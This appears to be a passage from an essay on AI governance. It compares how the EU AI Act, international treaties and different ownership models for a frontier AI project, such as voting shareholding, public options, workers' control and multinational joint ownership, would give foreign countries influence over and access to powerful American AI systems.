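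Foreigners may have more influence over American companies than over the American government. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue. Companies accept this because they want European customers. The Act does not cover AI that governments use only for military or national security purposes, so it would not apply to much of what a state monopoly did.

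Europeans have even used companies to put pressure on the US government. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down an agreement that let firms send Europeans' personal data to the United States, partly because Europeans had no proper way to challenge American surveillance. The firms badly needed a replacement, and in 2022 President Biden created a special court to review Europeans' complaints. The court does not tell complainants whether they were under surveillance, so it would hardly satisfy Pettit, but without the companies' interest in the data Europeans might have got nothing. A country with a small market has much less to bargain with.

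Under voting shareholding, American households would profit from sales to foreigners, who would get no share of the profit and could not elect a director. Rikap's proposal to give the fund to the world's people would share the money, but it would need an institution in which those people could vote. A public option offers foreigners the more modest benefit of continued access. Anyone who has downloaded Apertus can keep using it whatever the Swiss government decides, but this does not protect them from an attack with a stronger model. Workers' control would give a vote to the laboratory's foreign employees, and perhaps to people in Kenya or India who prepare its training data, but not to a hospital in either country.

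Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers they control and pool their resources with neighbours. A guarantee would turn access from a privilege into a right only if breaking the guarantee had consequences. A contract with Anthropic would not have been enough in June, because the company had to obey the Commerce Department. The guarantee would have to come from the US government, in a treaty that let allies withhold something, such as chipmaking equipment, if the US broke it.

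*AI anxiety* (Combs, 2025) reports a Pew poll in 25 countries, which found that people tended to trust their own country most to regulate AI, and the EU more than the United States or China. Trust in one's own government is highest in Southeast Asia, according to Stanford HAI. But nearly all frontier laboratories are in the United States and China, so Southeast Asian governments have no authority over them.

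Joint ownership by several countries is the only arrangement that would let foreign governments hold a project to account. Grant and Keohane found that international organisations are held to account more regularly than companies or powerful states, because member governments supervise them and control their budgets. But they answer mainly to their strongest members. Washington would keep the final say under Belfield's plan, and it started with a majority of the votes under Intelsat's rules. Sargent and colleagues found some American support for a multinational partnership, but they did not ask whether people would accept one that could outvote the United States.
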